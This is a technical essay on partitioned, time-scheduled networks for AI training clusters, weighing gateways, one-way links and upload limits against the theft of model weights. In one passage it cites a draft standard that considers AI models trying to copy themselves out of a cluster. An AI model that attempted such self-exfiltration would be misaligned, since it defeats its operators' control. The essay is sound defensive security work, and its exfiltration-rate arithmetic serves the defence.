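A real run does much more than one all-reduce. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) puts the number of collective operations at typically hundreds per iteration, because each layer of the model needs its own. Engineers can still work out the sizes beforehand. In the tutorial by Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), *The Life of a Token*, the data that one group of layers passes to the next takes up

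$$B \times T \times d \times s$$

bytes, where $B$ is the number of text sequences in the batch, $T$ the length of each, $d$ the width of the model and $s$ the bytes per number. The engineers choose all four before the run starts. One sequence of 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) in a model of width 16,384 makes 268 megabytes at two bytes per number, whatever the text is about.

So for an ordinary model, an engineer can list how much data each GPU sends to which others, and in what order, but it is harder to predict when each transfer will happen. *Symphony* (2026) reports that the steps of ring operations drift out of alignment in practice. Some GPUs start the next step while others are still finishing the last, the two steps compete for the same links, and the delay spreads around the ring. Communication already takes between 16% and more than 50% of each iteration in production clusters,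 so these delays slow training significantly.

A timetable would stop the drift by holding every GPU to its slot. But if a GPU finishes its calculation a millisecond after its slot begins, it has to wait for another slot, and its neighbour has nothing to forward in the meantime. Engineers would therefore have to make the slots long enough for the slowest GPU they expect, plus a margin. *MCCL* (2026) also describes grey failures, in which a component keeps working at reduced speed for thousands of iterations. The timetable would fail without a margin for these, but a generous margin would slow every iteration, even when all components are working normally.

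### Messages that depend on the text

Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, and their traffic is much less regular. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Because the experts are on different GPUs, the tokens are exchanged in an *all-to-all*, in which every GPU may send different data to every other GPU. A second all-to-all returns the results. How much data each GPU receives depends on the text being processed.

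*TopoEP* (2026) examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 such layers with 128 experts each and uses eight experts per token. In most layers, a few experts received several times an equal share of the tokens. The busiest experts also changed quickly. From one small batch to the next, 15.9% of the top eight changed when the model processed mathematics problems, and 20.0% when it processed program code.

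Past loads do not reliably predict future ones either. *UltraEP* (2026) found that loads are especially unstable early in training, while the router is still learning. A standard tool that rearranges experts according to their recent load could not keep up, and sometimes made the imbalance worse. *MixNet* (2025) found one helpful regularity when it recorded the traffic of Mixtral 8×7B on 128 GPUs in a production data centre. The amounts varied from iteration to iteration, but the all-to-all traffic stayed within groups of GPUs that hold the same layers.

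TTEthernet cannot handle traffic like this efficiently because it has no conditional messages, so a slot comes round even when there is nothing to send. But the model's designers can remove the variation. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes an option in NVIDIA's training software, *pad-to-max*, that pads every expert's input to the same limit with dummy data and drops tokens beyond the limit. NVIDIA added the option because some GPU optimisations need data of constant size, which a fixed network schedule also needs.

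The option has a price. Suppose that a batch of 16,384 tokens goes through a layer with 128 experts, eight per token. That makes 131,072 deliveries, or 1,024 per expert on average, and suppose the busiest expert gets four times the average:

- With a limit of 4,096, no token is lost, but the GPUs send four times as much data as they need to, and three quarters of it is padding.
- With a limit of 1,280, the GPUs send only 25% more than the average load requires, but the busiest expert loses 2,816 of its 4,096 tokens.

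Designers can also train the router to spread tokens more evenly, which reduces both drawbacks. A mixture of experts can therefore still follow a timetable, but designers must either waste bandwidth or change the training itself. Padding would also improve security, because somebody watching the network could no longer infer from the message sizes which experts a text had activated.

### A network that obeys a compiler

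The best evidence that AI traffic can follow a complete timetable comes from Groq, which makes accelerators. *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) describes a network in which software schedules every data transfer before the program starts.

This works because of how Groq builds its chips. On an ordinary GPU, nobody can say exactly how long an operation will take, since it depends on what happens to be in the cache and on who else wants the memory. Groq left out caches, hardware schedulers and everything else that makes decisions while the program runs. The compiler, which translates a model into instructions, therefore knows the duration of each instruction to the clock cycle. From there, the method has four parts:

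1. The compiler divides the model among the chips and calculates when each chip will finish each part.
2. It gives every 320-byte block of data a route and a departure cycle, so that no two blocks ever need the same link at once. Large transfers use several routes in parallel.
3. The chips align their clocks. Neighbours exchange the values of a counter every 256 cycles, and one of them adjusts to the other. On seven links within a node, the delay averaged about 217 cycles, with a standard deviation of less than 3.
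4. All chips start the program together. At scheduled moments they pause briefly to correct any drift that has built up.

The network needs no queues and no way for a receiver to signal a sender to slow down. The blocks do not carry addresses, because the instructions on each chip determine where the next block goes. For an all-reduce among 256 chips, Abts and colleagues calculate a network delay of about 2.2 microseconds, from three hops of 722 nanoseconds each.

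The design allows for up to 10,440 chips in 145 racks, but the measurements come from much smaller systems. A language model called BERT-Large ran 24,240 times on four chips. 99% of the runs finished within 1,225 microseconds, and all finished within 1,300. The compiler's prediction was within 2% of the measured time in most cases. Other versions of BERT ran on up to 16 chips. Abts and colleagues also give results for multiplying matrices on 100 to 300 chips, but these depend on assumptions about how the data reaches the chips.

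None of the models in these tests was in training. *TauLang* (2026), a programming language for chips of this kind, likewise presents them as a way to run finished language models with little delay. Memory is one obstacle to training on these chips. Each chip in the 2022 design holds 220 mebibytes, so the largest configuration would have about 2.4 terabytes. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, and training needs several times that for gradients and other data. Bandwidth is another obstacle. In systems with more than 264 chips, each chip gets about 14 gigabytes per second for distant traffic, a seventh of what an 800-gigabit adapter provides.

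Groq designed this network for speed, and it lacks a safeguard that a MILS designer would consider important: enforcement of the timetable outside the chips themselves. A TTEthernet switch discards a frame that arrives outside its window, so a compromised node cannot break the timetable for others. Groq's network has no separate switches. The chips forward one another's data, storing it briefly in their own memory on the way, so the timetable, though complete, depends on every chip following it. An intruder who could change the program on one chip could read whatever passed through it or send it somewhere else.

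A related design, bittide, aims to synchronise an entire data centre to the clock cycle so that software can schedule everything ahead of time. Bastiaan, Baaij and colleagues (2025) presented its first hardware implementation in *bittide*.

### Light paths and shifted jobs

Other techniques schedule part of the traffic. An *optical circuit switch* connects two of its ports with a continuous path of light, often by turning tiny mirrors. It does not read packets, so packets cannot queue inside it and a false label cannot divert a message. While the circuit lasts, only its two ends can use the path. A circuit is like a timetable slot but lasts longer, and a controller decides which circuits to set up next.

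Some designs change circuits during training. *MixNet*, for example, combines optical and ordinary switches and adapts the circuits to where the experts' traffic is heaviest. The network's arrangement then depends on the data instead of following a fixed timetable, so anyone who can see which circuits exist learns something about the job.

Operators can also stagger whole jobs. Suppose two jobs share a link, and each has 10-second iterations and communicates for the first 4 seconds. They compete for the link if they start together, but not if the second starts 5 seconds later. If the second job's iterations take 10.1 seconds, however, it slips by a tenth of a second each time, and after ten iterations the communication phases begin to overlap again. The scheduler therefore has to keep correcting the offset.

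These methods also aim at speed. Staggering jobs for speed doesn't require filling a silent job's time with dummy traffic, and a controller that lends an idle circuit to someone else reveals that it was idle, as TTEthernet does with unused slots. Operators may still adopt scheduled networks in clusters for their speed. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) reports irregular delays both within a collective and between neighbouring jobs, which a fixed schedule would remove.

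### Computing the timetable

Finding a timetable that satisfies all the constraints is hard in general, and published methods differ enormously in what they can solve. *Solving No-wait Scheduling for Time-Sensitive Networks with Daisy-Chain Topology* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and adds a method that requires every frame to pass through each switch without waiting. Exact methods find a timetable whenever one exists, but if the network can have any shape, they work only on very small problems. Heuristics are faster, but when one fails, the engineer usually can't tell whether a timetable exists.

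Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering only networks whose switches form a line, as they do along a train. For these networks, the problem becomes colouring a simple kind of graph, which a computer can do exactly in reasonable time. Geppert, Dürr and colleagues (2023) instead develop very fast heuristics for TTEthernet in *Just a Second*.

| Method | Flows | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
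| Machine learning (earlier work) | 100 | 9 switches | About 400 seconds |
| Tabu search, a heuristic (earlier work) | About 1,500 | Not restricted to a line | About 3 hours |
| Exact method for lines (2026) | About 45,000 | 32 switches in a line | About 30 minutes |
| Fast heuristics (2023) | More than 45,000 | 1,000 switches | From under a second to seconds |

The last row is encouraging because a single ring through 100,000 GPUs has 100,000 flows, about twice as many. A doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, *Scalable traffic engineering heuristics for time-triggered communication in real-time networks* (2026), also develops ways to leave room in a timetable for flows added later.

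These solvers are designed for thousands of unrelated flows, each with its own period and deadline, so they have to search for a schedule. Training traffic has far more structure. In a ring, all GPUs send pieces of equal size at the same time, each to one neighbour, and a formula can give a conflict-free schedule if the network has enough parallel paths. Groq's compiler relies on structure in a similar way. The size of the timetable is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than it looks, at least until a failure in the cluster disrupts that structure.

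### Keeping 100,000 clocks together

A fixed schedule needs more closely synchronized clocks on faster links, because each packet takes less time to send. A full-sized frame occupies a gigabit link for 12 microseconds, and TTEthernet's clocks only have to agree to within a small fraction of that time. A 4,096-byte packet occupies an 800-gigabit link for 41 nanoseconds.

*Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports how well clocks agreed in a cluster of 512 nodes that used the Precision Time Protocol, a common standard for accurate clocks. The median error was 48 nanoseconds and the largest was 310. With 2,048 nodes and an extra device in the chain, the largest was 620. (The older protocol that sets the clocks of most computers was off by 612 *micro*seconds in the median case.)

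Between one sender's slot and the next, a timetable has to leave a gap at least as long as the clocks may disagree. In the smaller cluster, two clocks might each be 310 nanoseconds off in opposite directions, which requires a gap of 620 nanoseconds. What this costs depends on the length of the slots:

| Length of each slot | Data per slot at 800 gigabits per second | Capacity lost to gaps |
|---|---|---|
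| 41 nanoseconds | One 4,096-byte packet | 94% |
| 10 microseconds | 1 megabyte | 6% |
| 2.5 milliseconds | 250 megabytes, one step of the ring | 0.02% |

Scheduling individual packets would waste nearly all of a link's capacity, while scheduling blocks of a megabyte or more would waste little. Better clocks would reduce the waste. Google Cloud describes Firefly, a system for synchronising clocks on ordinary data-centre hardware, and says financial exchanges need their internal clocks to agree within 10 nanoseconds. Even with clocks that precise, scheduling single packets would waste about a fifth of the capacity.

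Synchronising clocks is harder in optical networks. Some circuits last only microseconds, so the clocks must agree to within nanoseconds, and the messages that synchronise them travel over the same changing circuits. *Nanosecond Precision Time Synchronization for Optical Data Center Networks* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that finds new routes for these messages as the circuits change. A cluster that depended on synchronised clocks would also have to protect them from forged timing messages, like those that disrupted TTEthernet in the PCSPOOF attack.

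### A failure every 18 minutes

In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) uses the count for comparison, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that hardware caused 78% of the interruptions.

Newer runs are larger and fail more often. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, also from Meta, estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs suffers a failure every 18 minutes. It is useful to compare the rates per GPU:

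| Source of the figure | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, at its full 16,384 GPUs | About 51,000 |
| Muse Wonder models, from Meta's description of its Prometheus cluster | About 47,000 |
| Estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 |

Individual GPUs have apparently not become much more reliable, so clusters fail more often mainly because they have more parts. On a job with 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced only 5.3% of interruptions to switches and cables. But the traffic schedule has to change whenever a node leaves the job, whichever of its parts failed.

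If the whole job has to restart, recovery takes up to 10 minutes at this scale. Just opening all the connections takes about 200 seconds with 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000. With 10 minutes lost out of every 18, the cluster trains for only 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues therefore divide it into *replicas* of thousands of GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its replica stops and the others keep training. This cuts the lost time to 3 minutes per failure and raises useful training time to 80%.

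Smaller network faults are far more common than failed jobs, and today's clusters handle them by constantly changing routes. In the OpenAI and Microsoft networks, each connection spreads its packets over typically 128 to 256 paths, which the sending adapter picks at random. If a packet disappears, the adapter replaces that path with another within a few tens of microseconds. It later tests the old path and returns to it if it works. During one job on 75,000 GPUs, operators had to reboot four of the central switches. In the case Araujo and colleagues show in detail, throughput dipped when the switch first failed but did not change during the reboot.

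The switches in this network have static forwarding tables, which the operators write at installation and almost never change. This would suit a MILS designer, because the tables need checking only once. But the tables determine only where each path leads, while thousands of adapters independently choose which path each packet takes and when. Araujo and colleagues turned off the switches' own rerouting because it interfered with the adapters' rerouting, and they attribute the network's reliability to leaving these choices to the adapters.

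A timetable would take this freedom away. If a link on a scheduled route broke, every message in its slots would be lost until all the devices switched to a new timetable at the same moment. The fastest heuristics might compute one in seconds, but a network in which links fail constantly would rarely be on its original timetable. Preparing replacements in advance would not help much, because covering every possible loss of one or two servers, out of 12,500 with eight GPUs each, would require about 78 million configurations. In the microgrid, connecting a single new house could stop the whole system for an update, and a training cluster would need an update several times an hour.

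Groq accepts this problem on a small scale. Its links correct simple transmission errors without any delay. If an error is too severe to correct, the system reruns the whole calculation, using a spare node if the hardware is at fault. Keeping one spare per rack reserves 11% of the nodes. Repeating a calculation that lasts about a millisecond wastes little time, but Salpekar and colleagues' training steps take about 20 seconds each and involve the entire cluster.

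*Don't Let a Few Network Failures Slow the Entire AllReduce* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which a server has lost some of its bandwidth but keeps working. Its method rearranges the all-reduce so that the weakened server delays the others less. The best order of messages therefore depends on what is currently broken, which makes it harder to set that order before the run.

### Every message, or only fixed shares

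A complete timetable would prevent messages in a training cluster from delaying one another, the same protection that the encryption device got. This would require accelerators that finish each calculation at a predictable moment, constant padding for mixtures of experts, and a new timetable after almost every fault. Groq has met the first condition for running trained models, but nobody appears to have met all three for a large training run.

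An operator could instead divide the cluster into a few large domains and schedule only the traffic between them, giving it fixed shares of the bandwidth and letting each domain manage its own traffic. The replicas in Salpekar and colleagues' design would make natural domains, because the only collective operation that crosses between them is an all-reduce of the gradients, the most predictable traffic in the cluster. If all-to-all exchanges stay inside a replica, as they do in that design, their variation does not affect the schedule.

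The shares could be surprisingly small. Suppose that 100,000 GPUs form 25 replicas of 4,000, and that they train a model with 2 trillion parameters, the size that Salpekar and colleagues mention in describing one of their faults. At two bytes each, the gradients take up 4 terabytes. If each replica spreads these evenly, every GPU holds 1 gigabyte and exchanges it with its 24 counterparts in the other replicas. In a ring, it sends

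$$\frac{2 \times 24}{25} \times 1 = 1.92 \text{ gigabytes}$$

per training step. A fixed share of 5% of an 800-gigabit link carries 5 gigabytes per second, so the exchange would take 0.38 seconds. Even if no calculation could go on in the meantime, this would lengthen a 20-second step by less than 2%. The share would take up more of the links between buildings, where Meta's network has 2.8 times less capacity per GPU. There it would come to 14%.

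Such a timetable would be short. Data can flow in at most 600 directions between 25 domains, and a ring uses only 25 of them. If the cycle repeats every millisecond, a 5% share is a window of 50 microseconds, and a 620-nanosecond gap between windows takes up little more than 1% of that. Failures would rarely require a new timetable. When a GPU breaks, its replica drops out and its windows stay empty for a few minutes. When a link breaks, the adapters can choose another path within the same window, as long as the operator has reserved some spare capacity.

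A domain's share of the network can be a window in time or only a speed limit. TTEthernet offers windows for time-triggered messages and speed limits for rate-constrained ones. A speed limit is much easier to add to a cluster because it needs no common clock. It would stop a faulty or hostile domain from taking the bandwidth the others need, but one domain could still signal to another by delaying the other's packets.

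Windows would close that channel if nobody else could use an empty window. A trusted device at the border of each domain would have to open and close them, because a compromised GPU could ignore the timetable. Hiding a domain's silence from someone tapping the cables would also require the device to fill unused time with encrypted dummy data. In the example, the exchange needs 0.38 seconds of windows in every 20-second step, so about 98% of what crossed the border would be padding, but that padding would take up only about 5% of the link's capacity.

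An operator could use a cruder method that needs no clock on the networks that Araujo and colleagues describe. Each adapter in these networks connects to four or eight parallel networks, called *planes*, with separate switches. With eight planes, the operator could reserve one, or 12.5% of the bandwidth, for traffic between domains. That traffic would then not queue behind a domain's internal traffic in any switch. Domains that shared the reserved plane could still delay each other, and both kinds of traffic would still pass through the same adapter, where Kim and colleagues found that one user can slow down another.

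No published training network seems to use either method to keep domains apart. The arithmetic suggests that the network could spare the bandwidth. The trusted border device is the harder part, since it would have to keep to its time windows at hundreds of gigabits per second and still be simple enough to verify.

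## The argument for a partitioned training cluster, premise by premise

A border device is easier to verify if little traffic has to cross it, so a great deal depends on where the operator draws the borders. That choice is the last of five premises in the argument that a MILS-style guarantee could span thousands of training nodes:

1. The operator can list in advance which parts of the cluster may send data to which others.
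2. Somebody can supply good evidence that the adapters, switches and management programs enforce the list correctly.
3. Nothing reaches a node's memory without passing through those components.
4. The guarantee survives failures, repairs and changes of configuration.
5. The partitions fall where they protect the model's weights.

If all five premises are true, an intruder who takes over some of the machines still cannot steal the model. Without the fifth, the intruder could steal it through a listed flow even if the partitions blocked every unlisted one.

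### Listing the flows

A complete list for 100,000 GPUs would cover nearly 10 billion pairs of sender and receiver. The pairs that need to communicate differ from job to job, and in a mixture-of-experts model they also depend on the text. No engineer could check such a list. An operator who permitted everything that any job might need would forbid almost nothing.

A policy architecture records only which components may send data to which others, not when or how much. An operator who draws the whole training job as one box does not have to predict what happens inside it. Five boxes can have at most 20 one-way arrows between them, few enough for people to debate each one.

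Some of those arrows carry data that nobody can predict. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes storage systems that fetch documents from outside while a model is answering a question, and models that train continuously on live data. The operator can list the arrow from the outside to storage, but something still has to inspect what comes in. Training on a fixed collection of text is simpler, because the data can arrive and be checked before the run starts.

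So the flows can be listed if the boxes are large, but then the policy permits everything inside them.

### Evidence for the components that enforce the list

In the two-node encryption device, seven components had to work correctly to block one forbidden flow, and little public evidence exists about their equivalents in AI clusters. Guo and Tomlinson count firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Firmware in network adapters, GPUs and storage controllers runs with high privileges and survives an operating system reinstall. A cluster also contains thousands of copies of the same adapter, which would all share any flaw.

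Adding more layers of ordinary security software may not help much. In its report on protecting model weights, RAND (2024) discusses *zero-days*, flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about. An attacker with 50 zero-days is a much greater threat than one with 2, because 50 may be enough to get through several layers of defence. RAND expects the Chinese government to have early access to most zero-days that researchers in China report, because Chinese law requires them to tell the state first.

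Better hardware would help, but it takes years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for AI companies that expect attackers of this kind. It points out that chip makers have to design security features into a chip before manufacture, so customers need to ask for them while the design can still change.

The more promising reply is to rely on fewer components. If the operator puts a few gateways at the border of the job and does not rely on the adapters inside it, evaluators need to examine only the gateways. A gateway on a slow channel also has time to inspect data thoroughly. At 1 megabit per second, a byte arrives every 8 microseconds, which gives a 1-gigahertz processor 8,000 cycles to examine it. At 800 gigabits per second, a byte arrives every 10 picoseconds, a hundredth of one cycle. According to FAI's *Data Center Security Standards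 for AI*, monitoring methods that work in ordinary company networks may be infeasible at the speeds of AI clusters.

A slow gateway could run on a separation kernel, with one partition connected to the job, another connected to the outside, and a small filter between them. Rushby's encryption device has the same design with a different filter. Amazon's proofs for its isolation engine suggest that a large company could afford to verify a program of that size. Nobody seems to have produced similar proofs for the firmware of a GPU or a fast network adapter.

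### Other routes into memory

Each node usually has a second, much smaller computer on its motherboard, the *baseboard management controller* (BMC), which lets administrators restart and repair the node remotely. Guo and Tomlinson explain that BMCs have their own network and work independently of the node's operating system. A BMC can install firmware and change how the node starts. An operator who partitioned only the training network would overlook thousands of these connections, and an intruder who reached one could replace the software that the partitions depend on.

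An intruder could also reach the GPU through the node's main processor. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to block the host's access to sensitive memory by themselves, so that an intruder with full control of the host cannot override the block. They note that in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs this protection depends on the processor's trusted execution environment.

An accelerator that guards its own memory still takes instructions from a host. If that host is compromised, it could send operations that are harmless individually but together copy the weights to a place the host can read. Thiergart and colleagues call this a *composition attack* and mention two possible defences. The accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, as in a research design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, engineers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and check that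 no combination leaks anything. They say it is an open question whether either defence is feasible for real training jobs.

Data can also leave without a cable, because electronic equipment gives off radio signals that depend on what it is doing. The draft standard requires rack shielding that weakens these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power.

It is probably impossible to show that the memory of each of 100,000 GPUs can be reached only through an approved adapter. It is much easier to show that every cable leaving a room goes through an approved gateway, because people can inspect the room. The BMC network must also stay inside the room or go through a gateway. Rushby and Randell's 1983 design used this kind of *physical* separation, which depends on far less firmware than separation inside a shared fabric. Shielding and inspection still have to deal with radio signals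 and hidden transmitters.

### Failures and repairs

A job on 100,000 GPUs loses a node about every 18 minutes. If the policy named individual nodes, it would have to change just as often. People could not approve all those changes, so a program would have to make them. A thief who took over that program could add any arrow to the policy.

Stopping the job to investigate also wastes computing time. A one-hour pause on 100,000 GPUs loses more than 11 years of a single GPU's work. FAI notes that this loss complicates decisions about containing an intrusion. An operator who suspects one node may be tempted to let it run.

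Putting the partition boundary around the whole job removes most of the difficulty. The partition can then include spare nodes, the program that swaps them in, and the fabric manager that changes the routes. These programs can rearrange everything within the job, but they can't create a new path out because they don't control the gateways. Guo and Tomlinson place job schedulers in a separate management zone, but under this policy the part of the scheduler that reacts to failures would have to move into the job's partition.

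A few events still affect the wall:

- *A broken node leaves for repair.* Its disks and memory may hold weights, so somebody has to wipe or destroy them first.
- *A new or repaired node arrives.* It may carry altered firmware, so it needs inspection and a fresh attestation report before it joins.
- *A gateway fails.* It has to *fail closed*, which means that it blocks all traffic. A second gateway can take over, but only if it enforces the same limits.
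- *The operator updates a gateway.* D-MILS left the protection of settings on their way to a device out of its scope, and here that protection is essential. With only a handful of gateways, two people can install each update on the spot.

These events are rare enough for people to supervise. It is less clear whether a backup gateway can take over safely, and Thiergart and colleagues list the same question about encryption devices as unresolved.

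### Where the weights are

All the replies so far support one large partition around the job. However, this could expose the weights to every node inside the partition, so smaller partitions might work better.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, so its weights take up 2 terabytes. How the engineers divide the work among nodes determines how much of the model a thief gets from one compromised node.

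In *fully sharded* training, each GPU stores only a slice of the weights and collects the other slices when it needs them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) trained two small models this way in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, and every pass through a model gathered weights from all the nodes. A compromised node that saved what it received would have the whole model by the end of a single training step, using only flows that the policy has to permit.

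With several replicas, each group of nodes has a complete copy of the model. Partitions between replicas could limit how far one replica can disrupt the others, but they don't keep the model secret, because an attacker needs to steal only one copy. They also don't stop an attacker from sabotaging training with false gradients, since the all-reduce carries those to every replica.

Internal walls are more useful if different nodes hold different layers and pass on only intermediate results. If the engineers split the model into 16 groups of layers and never gather the weights across groups, each node has access to at most a sixteenth of the model, or 125 gigabytes. A thief would have to break into all 16 groups to steal the whole model. But the groups run the same software on the same hardware, so an attack that worked on one would probably work on the others. Each wall would also need gateways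 that can pass intermediate results at full speed, and such devices are the hardest to verify.

Internal walls therefore impose a heavy burden for little protection, which is a serious objection to copying the MILS approach node by node. The objection does not apply to the wall around the job, because a thief who has collected all 2 terabytes on one node still has to get them past that wall.

That wall only helps if no copies of the weights exist outside it. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, AI companies still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own computers and laptops, although the speaker expected this to become less common.

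### A policy for five domains

The example cluster has five domains. The *job* consists of the training nodes and their fabric. *Storage* holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the job saves so that it can restart after a failure. *Logging* collects measurements and error reports. *Administration* is where engineers read the logs and issue commands. The *outside* is everything else, including the company's ordinary network.

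Of the 20 possible arrows, the policy permits 10:

| From | To | What may pass | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Storage | Training data | Import gateway |
| Storage | Job | Training data, checkpoints | Checkpoint gateway |
| Job | Storage | Checkpoints, requests for data | Checkpoint gateway |
| Job | Logging | Measurements, error codes | Log gateway |
| Storage | Logging | Reports of disk faults | Log gateway |
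| Logging | Administration | Summaries and alarms | Ordinary security |
| Administration | Job | Signed software, start and stop commands | Command gateway |
| Administration | Storage | Signed software, maintenance commands | Command gateway |
| Administration | Outside | Reports, email | Ordinary security |
| Outside | Administration | Email, software from suppliers | Ordinary security |

The policy relies on four trusted gateways:

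- The **import gateway** passes data inwards over a fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. It admits only data that has passed screening.
- The **checkpoint gateway** encrypts every checkpoint on its way to storage and decrypts it on the way back. It keeps the key to itself, so neither the job nor storage can read it.
- The **log gateway** sends one record of 1,250 bytes every 10 milliseconds, whether or not there is anything to report. This comes to 1 megabit per second. The fixed schedule also prevents the job from signalling through the timing of its messages.
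- The **command gateway** passes only commands that two people have signed. Replies come back through the log gateway.

BMCs count as part of the node they sit on, so their commands and reports go through the same gateways.

Guo and Tomlinson divide a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. Their management zone includes monitoring and the administrators' tools, so data flows in both directions between it and the nodes. Separating monitoring from administration lets the operator use one-way links, with a high-bandwidth link for software going in and a low-bandwidth link for measurements coming out.

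To test the policy, suppose a thief controls all five domains but none of the gateways. Let $D$ be any group of domains that includes the job but not the outside, and let $c_{ij}$ be the capacity of the link from domain $i$ to domain $j$. Anything that leaks has to cross out of $D$ somewhere, so the leak rate $L$ satisfies

$$L \le \sum_{i \in D,\ j \notin D} c_{ij}.$$

If $D$ is the job and storage together, the only arrows that leave it lead to logging, and both go through the log gateway. The thief therefore gets at most 1 megabit per second, no matter how badly the rest of the company's security has failed. The fast link between the job and storage is not in the sum because it stays inside $D$.

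The result assumes that the table lists every physical connection, including broken disks that leave the building. Encryption protects the checkpoints on the disk, but a compromised job could hide weights in the pattern of its requests for training data, because storage has to be able to read those requests. This is Rushby's bypass problem again, and the simplest remedy is to destroy old disks.

### What a narrow exit achieves

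A file of $S$ bytes takes $8S/C$ seconds to cross a link that carries $C$ bits per second. For 2 terabytes, this gives:

| Speed of the exit | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 800 gigabits per second, one fast adapter | 20 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | About 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | About 185 days |

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* observes that model weights are much larger than most secrets, which is where the idea of limiting how much data can leave the cluster comes from. Such a limit could work even if the attacker fully controlled the servers behind it, and it is fairly simple to enforce. Rinberg, who has co-written papers on the subject, reports that Anthropic has adopted upload limits. Like Rushby's censor, these limits slow a leak but do not stop it.

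A thief could cut the 185 days to 46 by rounding each weight to 4 bits, which would make the model somewhat worse. Both figures are for a thief who uses the whole exit, but that would leave no room for real logs, and somebody would notice. With a tenth of the capacity, even the rounded copy would take more than a year. The thief would also have to hide a frozen copy of the model inside the cluster all that time, because training changes the weights at every step.

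This leaves the operator with less detailed logs. Shared equally among 100,000 GPUs, 1 megabit per second gives each GPU 10 bits per second, or one 100-byte message every 80 seconds. Programs inside the job would have to summarise the measurements before sending them. The total still comes to 10.8 gigabytes a day, far more than engineers could read.

A public service needs a much wider exit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the output of a large model at up to about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At two bytes per token, a rack of 72 GPUs sends 1.4 megabytes per second, or 2 terabytes in 16 days. A hundred such racks would send as much in under 4 hours. A narrow exit therefore suits a training cluster, whose only large product is the model. The finished model can leave on an encrypted disk that two people carry out together. It then needs different protection wherever it serves customers.

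Limiting bandwidth gives small secrets almost no protection. A 256-bit key crosses a 1-megabit-per-second link in about a quarter of a millisecond, so the checkpoint key must never enter the job. Ten megabytes of source code take 80 seconds. In a later report, RAND concluded that *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how behind a model, are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories.

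### What published requirements call for

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably withstand. A system at Security Level 5 (SL5) can probably withstand top-priority operations by the most capable institutions, roughly the leading intelligence services. The measures for Level 4 already resemble the five-domain policy. They include isolated storage for weights, hardware-enforced limits on the output rate, and specialised hardware for every external interface. The levels build on one another, so SL5 requires at least these measures.

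The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, is turning the highest level into detailed requirements, with help from security engineers at AI companies. It wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is designed to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its central idea is the *Weight Enclave*, an isolated network that contains every system with direct access to the weights, including those used for training.

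The enclave's border matches the border of the job domain closely:

- Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that theft takes too long even if nobody detects it. The draft does not give a figure, and lists the right limit as an open question.
- Only tested and signed software may run inside. Engineers may not write and run code there interactively.
- Data from outside waits in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening.

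In other ways the draft is stricter. Each enclave sits inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside. Accelerators must authenticate one another and encrypt the data they exchange. The draft also mentions models that might try to copy themselves out of the cluster, but leaves specific measures against this to later versions. The limit on the exit would work against these models too, since it applies regardless of the sender.

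The strictest rule, which could also be the hardest to follow, is that an enclave must fit in one facility and may not connect to other enclaves over a network. Anything too large for the narrow exit has to travel on encrypted disks. Guo and Tomlinson describe the opposite trend, with Microsoft connecting distant data centres by dedicated fibre to train one model together. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rule might make such training infeasible. As a speculative example, they suggest that couriers could bring the sites' gradients together once a day. At 20 seconds per step, the sites would exchange results every 4,320 steps, compared with every 500 in a low-communication training method that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested.

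The draft is having some influence. NIST (2026) scheduled a talk on it for a July workshop on data-centre security. According to MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 team is building mock data centres in coordination with AI companies.

The *fixed set* proposal limits connections for a different reason. Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit it to Kulp and colleagues (2024), who described small groups of chips with fast links inside each group and no easy way to connect the groups. Each group could run a finished model, but the groups could not train a large one together. A government could use fixed sets to check that another country is keeping an agreement not to train new models. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, suggests selling chips in fixed sets to enforce export rules.

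Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a software version of the limit on two nodes with two GPUs each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the nodes, while a model answering text questions needed about 10 kilobytes. The low-communication method sent bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, far above the proposed threshold of 1 megabyte per second. That threshold would also slow a thief, since transferring 2 terabytes would take 23 days. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also suggests that controls on how accelerators connect could help protect weights during training.

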